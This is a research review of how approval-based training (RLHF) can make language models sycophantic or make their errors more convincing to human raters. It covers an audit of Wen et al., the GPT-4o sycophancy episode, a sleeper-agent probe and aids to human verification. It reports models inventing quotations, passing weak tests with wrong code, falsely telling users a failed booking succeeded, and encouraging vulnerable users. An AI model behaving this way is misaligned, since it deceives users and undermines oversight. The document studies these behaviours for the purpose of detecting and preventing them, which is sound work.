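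The theorem shows what must go wrong when RLHF selects the wrong behaviour, but not how often this happens in practice. It applies when evidence is missing, not when raters misunderstand it, although a log that nobody has time to read may have much the same effect as a hidden one. Raters who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI behaved would not make this mistake on average, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic. They also tried giving the learning algorithm information about raters' beliefs. This produced the best behaviour in three of four test settings, but not in the one described above, where raters' choices did not reveal enough about what they wanted.

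### Flattery, indifference to truth and convincing arguments

People often confuse three effects of approval training. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear. Indifference to truth means making a claim because it wins approval, even when the system has information showing that the claim is false. The third effect is convincing wrong arguments, which can persuade people who did not already favor the conclusion.

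Flattery, indifference to truth, and convincing wrong arguments each call for a different test. Researchers can detect flattery by changing the user's stated opinion and checking whether the answer changes too. They can detect indifference to truth by checking whether a claim conflicts with information the system demonstrably has. To measure how convincing a wrong argument is, they can show it to independent people and count how many accept it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, adds that a model can be polite without endorsing a false premise, so tests should score agreement and correctness separately.

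A behaviour can fit more than one category. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which chatbots were asked to analyse famous poems that the user had attributed to the wrong poet. The chatbots often repeated the mistake, although they named the right poet when asked directly. This is both flattery and indifference to truth, but it would not fool a reader who knew the poem.

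Most of the evidence from training data concerns flattery, so it bears only indirectly on whether reviewers can catch errors. A reviewer who doesn't share the user's mistaken belief may find a flattering answer easy to reject.

### What paid raters reward

Paid raters miss errors, and a confident tone seems to make them miss more. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer in different styles and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The crowdworkers could look things up online, but they earned £0.60 per pair of responses and a median of just over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair. The researchers checked a sample more carefully themselves.

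| Style of response | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Responses with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses in each style, so their figures could be off by around ten percentage points, but the gap between the errors they found in authoritative responses and those crowdworkers reported is too large to be chance.

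Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of responses and gave more assertive ones higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68), though higher quality may itself make a response seem more assertive. In a related experiment, factual errors lowered quality ratings much less than refusals did. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models whose responses had similar quality ratings. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

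Sharma and colleagues tested whether crowdworkers preferred responses that agreed with the user, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset collected by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response they chose. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the crowdworkers also favoured truthful responses.

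The researchers then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a well-written response endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may be partly because it scores detailed responses higher, since the bare correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored above the false response, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response still scored higher 45% of the time.

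Crowdworkers also usually chose the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. The misconceptions weren't their own and they couldn't look anything up, so the test was more about convincing wrong arguments than flattery. The researchers had told a model to agree with the user and then picked the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows what a persuasive model could get past raters, but not that ordinary training produces such responses.

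Reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model increased some forms of sycophancy, while using the reward model to choose the highest-scoring of several responses reduced others. The model being trained was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how the effect can go either way. In the idealised form of RLHF that they analyse, the probability of each response after training is proportional to

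(its probability before training) × exp(β × its reward)

where β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. When β is small, agreement with a false claim becomes more common if agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than corrections, and less common if they earn a lower one. When β is large, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can reverse the result. If the model almost always corrects the user before training, there is little agreement to amplify.

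To measure how often rewards favour agreement with a false claim, researchers generated 64 responses endorsing the claim and 64 correcting it for each of many prompts, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several responses from an ordinary chatbot made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of responses. On the remaining prompts, it made agreement less common. Training a chatbot with these reward models would therefore encourage it to correct the user on most prompts but to reinforce the user's mistake on a large minority.

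A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this account might imply. It used a language model to judge how far each response in three datasets agreed with the user and whether agreement was appropriate. Raters more often preferred the response that agreed more with the user, but the margin was small and often largest where the user was right. Raters are right to favour agreement with true claims, but a reward model could learn from them that agreement is good in general.

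Replacing human raters with AI does not necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge and scoring rules that emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model's rate of inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than when the rules played those values down. The researchers had selected values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

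### What users reward

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's requests, following the developer's instructions. Users rate answers to their own questions, often with a single click, and may want reassurance or a quick result. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that users' ratings therefore reward sycophancy more than paid raters' do. A user with a false belief may prefer an answer that confirms it, while a paid rater may not share that belief.

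They did not test this conjecture, but the datasets Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed offer some relevant evidence. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable than the alternative, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morality or relationships | High-stakes claims |
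|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website comparing chatbots | +8.6 | +23.4 | +16.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of a user | +10.6 | +3.4 | +2.9 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

Real users showed by far the strongest preference for agreement when they were wrong about a moral or personal matter and when the stakes were high. This fits the conjecture, but across all claims the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than users did. The datasets also differ in their topics and the models that wrote the responses, and some figures may rest on little more than 100 comparisons.

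To test the effects of training directly on users' ratings, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage them from booking at all.

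This is much like the hidden installation error in Lang and colleagues' example, but it emerged from training a real language model. It is a clear case of indifference to truth, since the error message was available to the model. The user had no way to check, so no flattery or elaborate argument was needed.

In another setting, simulated users asked for support with harmful urges, such as drug use. Only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, and the background descriptions of those users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving the other users appropriate advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The simulated ratings may not resemble those of real users, so the experiment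 shows that such training can produce this behaviour but doesn't measure how often that happens.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that was trained partly on users' ratings. The company released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

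OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a later post, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the view that users' ratings reward flattery more than a developer's other training signals do.

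But the ratings may not have been the only cause. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. Memory could plausibly matter, because when Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, without any further training.

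OpenAI's checks before release also relied partly on approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary of the episode, reports that automated evaluations had missed the problem and that the model seemed slightly off to some testers. The company released the model anyway because users in trials had responded well. Such a trial cannot reliably catch a model that has learned to please users at the expense of accuracy, because it measures the same approval that training rewarded.

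## The direct test of whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch

Wen and colleagues, in a 2024 preprint presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, tested directly whether training on approval makes errors harder to catch. They trained a model this way and had people judge its answers without seeing the correct answers. After the training, people accepted many more of the model's wrong answers. But a later audit found faults in the training set-up that make it doubtful whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect.

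### Reading questions and programming problems

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Three to five people with no time limit had settled the right answer to each question. Wen and colleagues cut the four answer options to two, the right one and the wrong one with the most votes. The model had to pick one and write an argument for it.

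The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithm exercises. The model wrote a Python program for each exercise, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the official tests, which averaged 34 per exercise. The model didn't argue that its program was correct, so this task measures people's ability to find faults in code rather than to resist a persuasive explanation.

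The team used small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained each model to imitate sample answers, then applied reinforcement learning, and compared its outputs before and after the reinforcement learning step.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, checked the reading answers. They had three minutes per question, with the full passage beside the model's answer and argument. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering checked the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. No evaluator knew which version of the model had produced an output or saw the same question twice.

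Evaluators rated their confidence that the output was right on a five-level scale from 0% to 100%. The team counted ratings above 50% as acceptance, so "unsure" counted as rejection.

These evaluators were probably more careful than most paid raters. The team started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and after a practice round it dropped those who were careless, agreed blindly with the model or seemed to be using ChatGPT. It also paid evaluators more for correct verdicts.

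### Three substitutes for human approval

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two experiments, each with a different reward model. The task-specific reward model learned from human verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY passages, which the team took from an earlier study of AI debate. The general reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena.

No dataset of human judgments of programs was large enough to train a reward model, so the team based the reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The team therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest official tests for its exercise.

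This rule matched people's judgment fairly well. Its verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators. True correctness had a weaker correlation with the evaluators' verdicts, at 0.49. But the programming model's reinforcement learning used no human ratings, so that experiment is only analogous to RLHF.

### More approval without more right answers

People approved more outputs after each of the three kinds of training, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the general reward model, the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 percentage points.

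| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Mistaken verdicts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so training cannot have raised the rate just by removing obvious errors. Each reading question had only two options, so both versions of the model must have defended the same wrong one, and only the argument differed. The comparison is less controlled for the programming questions, because two wrong programs can differ in how wrong they are.

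In each experiment, Wen and colleagues sampled about 100 questions that both versions of the model got right, about 100 that both got wrong, and another 50 on which they differed. The 150 hours of human evaluation left time for little more than one verdict per output. With so few verdicts, sampling error gives each increase a margin of about 13 points either way, which is smaller than the observed increases of 18 to 24 points. The programming result is less certain than this margin suggests, because only ten people supplied all of its verdicts.

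The figures also show whether people became more accepting in general or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Let A be the share of all outputs that people approve, E the share of verdicts that are mistaken, and C the share of outputs that are right. A mistaken verdict either approves a wrong output or rejects a right one, so

share of all outputs that are wrong and approved = (A + E − C) / 2

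With the general reward model, approval rose by 9.4 points, mistaken verdicts rose by 7.4 and correctness fell by 1.8. For every 100 answers, people therefore approved 9.3 more wrong ones and only 0.1 more right ones.

The programming result is similar if correctness stayed the same, with about 14 more wrong programs approved per 100 and no more right ones. With the task-specific reward model, people approved about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and about 5 fewer right ones. (A two-point gain in correctness would change these figures by only one point.)

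People seem to have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just more willing to accept any answer. In most of the earlier experiments with written explanations, people accepted more wrong answers but also more right ones. Here they accepted more wrong answers but hardly any more right ones. After the model's task-specific training, their verdicts were wrong more than half the time, although chance may account for part of the excess over 50%.

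People also became surer of their mistakes. On the reading questions, they more often endorsed wrong answers with 100% confidence. On the programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that programs for hard exercises can have hidden bugs. The payment scheme discouraged people from choosing 50%, so these levels don't reliably measure how sure they felt.

### How the errors became convincing

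Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' comments to find out what had misled them. The reading model invented evidence even before reinforcement learning, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, evaluators found the invented evidence more convincing. One question asked what would happen if funds were redirected to open-access journals. The trained model defended the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

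The trained model also quoted real sentences that did not support its answer. These are harder to catch than invented quotes because an evaluator who looks them up will find them in the passage. Before training, the model often exposed its errors by defending one option and then drifting into arguing for the other. After training, it argued for one option throughout, and the gaps in its reasoning were harder to see.

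Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, whereas those from the untrained model typically failed the first. On one exercise, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the official ones. In other examples the trained model's program was better, so some of the additional wrong programs that evaluators accepted may have been closer to working.

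The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled branching, so evaluators relied more on tests, which these programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

All of this can happen without the model learning anything about people. Rewarding programs for passing two easy tests favours code that handles easy cases, and it gives no credit for clarity. People who check code with a few easy tests will then miss the remaining faults. The examples are cases the researchers selected, so they show how people went wrong but not how often each problem occurred.

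### Checks on evaluators and rewards

Wen and colleagues compared each evaluator's error rate on the two versions of the model to check whether a few gullible people had produced the whole effect. The error rate was higher on the trained version for 71% of evaluators in the reading experiment with the task-specific reward model, 76% in the one with the general reward model and 90% in the programming experiment. The average increase was clearly significant in both reading experiments (p = 0.003 in each) but only just significant among the ten programmers (p = 0.049).

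Evaluators also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model as the untrained one. On the reading questions, they used the full three minutes for both. On the programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds for the trained model and 540 for the untrained model, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained model.

The team also trained models with a perfect reward, given only when an answer was right or a program passed every official test. Evaluators judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, evaluators' approval rose slightly or fell, and their acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the reward led the model to exploit human weaknesses.

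The programming results support this conclusion fairly well, since evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched the truth better. On the reading questions, however, the perfect reward differed from the others both in being accurate and in giving no credit for the argument. The arguments were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure", which counted as rejection. An accurate reward that also favoured good arguments might still have made the remaining errors persuasive.

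Rewarding correctness, without relying on flawed human ratings, can also make answers hard to check and errors easy to miss. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), reinforcement learning on correctness alone led a model to write solutions very unlike human ones, which people found difficult to evaluate under a time limit.

### The probe that missed the errors

If people can't tell that an output is wrong, a signal inside the model might still reveal the error. Researchers look for these signals with a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while it processes text.

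"Sleeper agents" are models deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Given one flawed and one sound program from a sleeper agent, an earlier probe could tell which was which 99.3% of the time. Its designers built it from a pair of simple examples in which an AI answers yes or no when asked whether it is helpful. Wen and colleagues tried a modified version on their trained programming model, and it did little better than guessing, even after they adjusted the probe's settings to get the best result.

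The result shows the risk of testing detectors only on models built to misbehave. It is weaker evidence about whether the trained model was hiding anything. A sleeper agent switches between two modes of behaviour, and the probe can detect the switch. The programming model may have had only one mode, in which it wrote code that passed easy tests, with no internal sign of whether the code was right. If so, reading its internal state would not help people catch its coding errors.

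### The audit of the training code

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, presented at ICLR in 2026) examines the code behind these experiments and argues that Wen's team did not test an ordinary RLHF set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Carroll co-wrote the study described earlier in which a model trained on simulated users' ratings learned to hide a failed booking.

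Chandna and colleagues, who had planned to build on the work, reran the reading experiment with the general reward model and got the same training result: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each favored one letter, A or B, and chose it about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen's team had released already chose B in 88.5% of cases. Because such a model picks its letter almost regardless of the question, it can earn more reward only through its arguments.

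They traced the problem to information lost when the training code cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They showed GPT-4o the full and shortened passages and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. In about 86 to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that it did not. GPT-4o answered more than 90% of the questions correctly from the full passages, so it understood them well, but nobody seems to have checked its judgments about the shortened ones.

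The reward models received even less information. They were given the question, the two options and the model's argument, but no part of the passage. They could therefore distinguish real quotations from invented ones, and right answers from wrong ones, only by how plausible they sounded. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, so Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their criticism when they write that the paper never mentions these restrictions. But the main text calls the set-up a standard RLHF pipeline and does not discuss what was missing.

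The model therefore usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could not have recognised it. Under these conditions, training can do little except make the arguments sound more convincing.

In Wen's own results, the reading model trained with the perfect reward became more accurate, which doesn't fully fit this account. If that model also saw only shortened passages, it must have found clues in the opening text or in the wording of the options.

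### The rerun with full passages

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model after making three changes. They gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. They replaced Llama 2, which can take in only 4,096 tokens, with the newer Llama 3.1. They rewrote the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered and the reward model looked for evidence. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but again left out part of the passage.

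| Set-up | Accuracy after training | Did reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original prompts, shortened passages | About 50% | Yes |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, full passages | About 70% | No |
| Llama 3.1, new prompts, shortened passages | Little better than guessing | No |

The audit gives the starting accuracy for the full-passage run as 36% in one place and 49% in another, and the final accuracy as 70% or 72%. By any of these figures, the model's accuracy rose by at least 21 percentage points. This is good evidence that access to the passage greatly affects accuracy.

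The reward hacking (raising the reward without achieving what it was meant to measure) disappeared even when Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages to remove the information again. The new model or the new prompts must therefore have been enough to prevent it, but they did not test those two changes separately. Their summary states that the missing information was entirely responsible for the hacking, but this result makes the cause less clear.

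The new prompts describe a system that marks a quotation as verified if it appears word for word in the story, and they instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. These prompts may have mattered more than they seem to, because invented quotations were among the main ways the original model misled people.

Chandna and colleagues also defined reward hacking more narrowly than the original finding requires, as rising reward together with falling accuracy. Wen's central claim was that people approved more wrong answers without a matching gain in correctness, which can happen while accuracy stays flat or improves. The model trained on full passages still got about 30% of questions wrong, and nobody tested with people whether those wrong answers had become more convincing.

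Suppose accuracy rose from 50% to 70% while acceptance of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original experiment. Out of every 100 answers, people would then accept about 21 wrong ones instead of 23. They would miss slightly fewer errors, but each remaining error would be much harder to catch. The audit gives good reason to doubt that the model would stop improving at the task, but it does not test whether people get worse at spotting the remaining errors.

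The auditors reran only one of the three experiments, because each training run needed eight expensive processors for about three days and they had an academic budget. They did not rerun the experiment that used the task-specific reward model, which lacked the same information, or retrain the programming model.

### Whether the missing information was realistic

Wen's team replied in a statement included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the version of the audit posted on LessWrong. They say the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate real raters, who don't have time to read a long article to check every answer. They add that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts.

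They also deny that they engineered the deception. They did not prompt the model to deceive, train it on deceptive examples or reward deception directly. The reward models had flaws, but so do most measures that developers train on, and the model could mislead people as well as the reward model.

The reply is partly right, since raters do approve answers they have not fully checked. But even a hurried rater can look at the passage. Wen's evaluators had three minutes with it, and their verdicts were right nearly 60% of the time before the model underwent reinforcement learning. A reward model without the passage is in a considerably worse position to judge answers. According to the audit, the judges in the earlier debate study, whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model, also lacked the full story. However, they had help that the reward model did not, such as opposing arguments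 and a tool that verified quotations.

During training, the model saw only a small part of the passage, and the raters' hurry does not explain why. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the whole document. Limited computing power may explain why the text was shortened, but that does not make the result typical of what developers with larger budgets would get.

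The reply also calls the trained model a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers deliberately give a problem so they can study it. A LessWrong reader objected that the original paper contrasts itself with such studies and that later papers cite it as a natural example of the problem. The objection is fair, because the paper criticises earlier work for using rewards designed to be hacked and claims to show what emerges from standard practice.

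### How much of the finding survives

The audit does not undermine the human evaluation. People who had the full passage accepted the same wrong options much more often after the model had learned to argue for them. The training included no instruction to deceive. Wen and colleagues therefore showed that optimising a flawed measure of approval can make a model's errors more convincing to people as well as to the reward model.

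It is unsettled how often ordinary RLHF makes errors harder to catch. The reading experiments show what happens when a model cannot find the right answer and its judge cannot check the answer it gives. A fault in the code created those conditions for most of the questions, but they can also arise without one. For instance, a model may face a research problem beyond its ability, and the person rating its answer may lack the expertise or time to notice the error. Nobody has measured what share of real training consists of such cases.

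The audit casts less doubt on the programming experiment. The experiment's code cut off the exercise description in roughly 30 to 35% of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit may have encouraged the dense, unreadable programs that evaluators struggled with, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The experiment's main weakness as evidence about RLHF is that its reward came from two easy tests rather than people's ratings. It is more direct evidence about the common practice of training models to pass automatic tests that do not cover every case.

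### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated the human evaluation with a repaired version of the training. Several later experiments bear on parts of the finding.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model's answers before and after RLHF. The share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. In a marketplace scenario, the trained model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and true but misleading statements. These changes could plausibly make errors harder to catch, but the comparison did not measure how many errors people caught.

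Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested what happens when developers reward models for writing programs that pass weak tests. Zhang trained small models on the same exercises with one of two rewards. One used the exercises' original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about 100 additional tests. If training on weak tests teaches a model to exploit them, wrong programs that pass should become more common as training goes on.

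The share of such programs did not rise over 400 training steps. It stayed flat in two families of models and fell in a third. Untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, which suggests that training with weak tests reinforced existing mistakes without adding new ones, though Zhang treats this explanation as exploratory. On exercises held back from training, the model trained with more tests scored only 0.2 points higher. The models were smaller than Wen's, and nobody asked people to check the programs, so the study could have missed a decline in readability.

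*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test with people, using a model that describes images. Ten participants judged whether 100 wrong descriptions from each version of the model matched the images. They caught 70% of the errors from the original model but only 60% after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. They caught 77.2% when the reward also penalised errors that people find hard to spot.

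The fall from 70% to 60% is in the same direction as Wen's result, although the training rewarded correctness, not approval. The fall is only weak evidence that training made individual errors more convincing. With ten participants and 100 errors per version, the difference could be chance. Pang and colleagues also did not limit the comparison to details that both versions got wrong. On a separate set of questions, the training raised accuracy from 53% to 81% where people easily spot mistakes, and from 33% to 57% where they often miss them. Removing so many obvious errors could lower the detection rate even if the remaining errors were no harder to catch.

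## Experiments on what helps people catch wrong answers

Several teams have looked for ways to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. They have reduced the effort of checking answers, delayed the AI's advice, added sources, had a second AI argue the other side, and trained models to write solutions that are easy to verify. The clearest gains came when people could check an answer against something the AI had not made up.

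### Making answers cheaper to check

According to *In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. Their main example is an AI that is asked whether a maze has a way out and answers yes. If the AI adds that mazes with this layout usually have an exit, the reader has a reason to believe the answer but cannot confirm it without solving the maze. If the AI draws a route to the exit, the reader can check whether the line crosses a wall. Computer scientists call this kind of proof a certificate, which may take a long search to find but very little time to check.

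Whether highlighted words help people check an answer depends on the question. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that a review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

A certificate does not have to describe how the AI found its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, warns that explanations that misrepresent how a model works can give people unjustified confidence in it. Such misrepresentation matters to someone predicting how the model will behave on other cases, but a legal route to the exit is enough to check the answer to a single maze.

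A faulty certificate often doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. A legal route proves that a maze has an exit, but if the AI's route goes through a wall, the maze may still have one, and a reader who spots the fault still has to solve the maze. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the AI must name the nearest. A route to the chosen exit doesn't show that the others are farther away, so they suggest showing the shortest route to each exit. This would be a full proof only in a maze without loops, where each exit has a single route. Otherwise the AI could draw a needlessly long route to another exit, and the reader would have no quick way to tell.

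Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24 they did not, and in the remaining three they did so even without the explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting after the results were out, so they may have been more likely to call an explanation checkable if it had worked.

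One of the five favourable results comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five experiments with 731 people. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, and accept it unchecked when checking isn't worth the effort. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits, only one of which led out. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and this route ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

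The highlighted route did not detectably change how often people accepted wrong exits on small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25), but it led people to accept fewer on large mazes (50 by 50). The researchers argue that a small maze takes so little effort to solve that a route saves the reader almost no work. Their hypotheses concerned only wrong answers, but in an exploratory analysis, overall accuracy on the large mazes also rose. So if the routes also made people reject some right answers, they did so less often than they helped people catch wrong ones.

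Other participants got the route as written directions ("left, left, up, right"). People accepted about as many wrong exits with these directions as with no explanation, even though the directions contain the same information as the highlighted line and could in principle be used to check the answer just as well. This is presumably because following dozens of directions across a grid is hardly easier than solving the maze.

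People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct maze earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In the last experiment, participants could take 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer, or fewer credits for one with an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted route on a medium maze than on a small one. People were therefore willing to give up credits to make checking easier, which supports the view that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort.

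In one version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw this version, and each was shown three wrong exits. The design is also of limited use, because software that can detect when its route has crossed a wall could withhold the answer instead.

The experiments tested explanations under the most favorable conditions, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model defending a wrong diagnosis may cite a real symptom and draw a plausible conclusion from it, leaving the reader no obvious error to find. Some answers can't be checked at all when they are given. For example, nobody can verify today whether a defendant will commit another crime next year, however good the explanation.

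### Making people think before they see the advice

Designers can also change when people see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that they call cognitive forcing functions, meant to make people think about a case for themselves. In one, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in the third they clicked a button to see it. In the ordinary designs used for comparison, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately.

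The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and a replacement for each meal. In a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

The table covers the first step, picking the ingredient to replace. The row for right suggestions is approximate because it was calculated from the other figures.

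| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct choices when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Correct choices when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing made people 16 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. They also seem to have followed slightly fewer right suggestions, which is why their overall accuracy hardly changed. From these figures, d' (the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones) comes to about 0.2 with the ordinary explanations and 0.5 with cognitive forcing. That would be a real gain, though from a very low base. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI did.

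On the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement, the benefit was smaller. When the AI was wrong, correct decisions rose from 3% to 9%, while over-reliance fell from 30% to 26%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. The three forcing designs (an initial answer, a delay and a button) did not differ significantly. In the skin-image study described earlier, seeing the AI's answer first or second made no significant difference among doctors and lay people.

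This experiment's evidence that users dislike cognitive forcing is weaker than its frequent citation suggests. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the system often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but neither of these two differences was significant. A more worrying result for designers is that people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse on the meals the AI got wrong.

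Cognitive forcing also mainly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking, so a company that adopted it might help the reviewers who needed it least. When the AI was wrong, these people's correct decisions on the full task rose from 2% to 11% with cognitive forcing. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking less, they rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

Leaving out part of the explanation is a milder way to make people think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Some saw the AI's solution with a full explanation, some with a partial one and some with none. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance in both tasks. In both, people can finish checking the answer themselves by adding up the lengths along a path or rereading a sentence.

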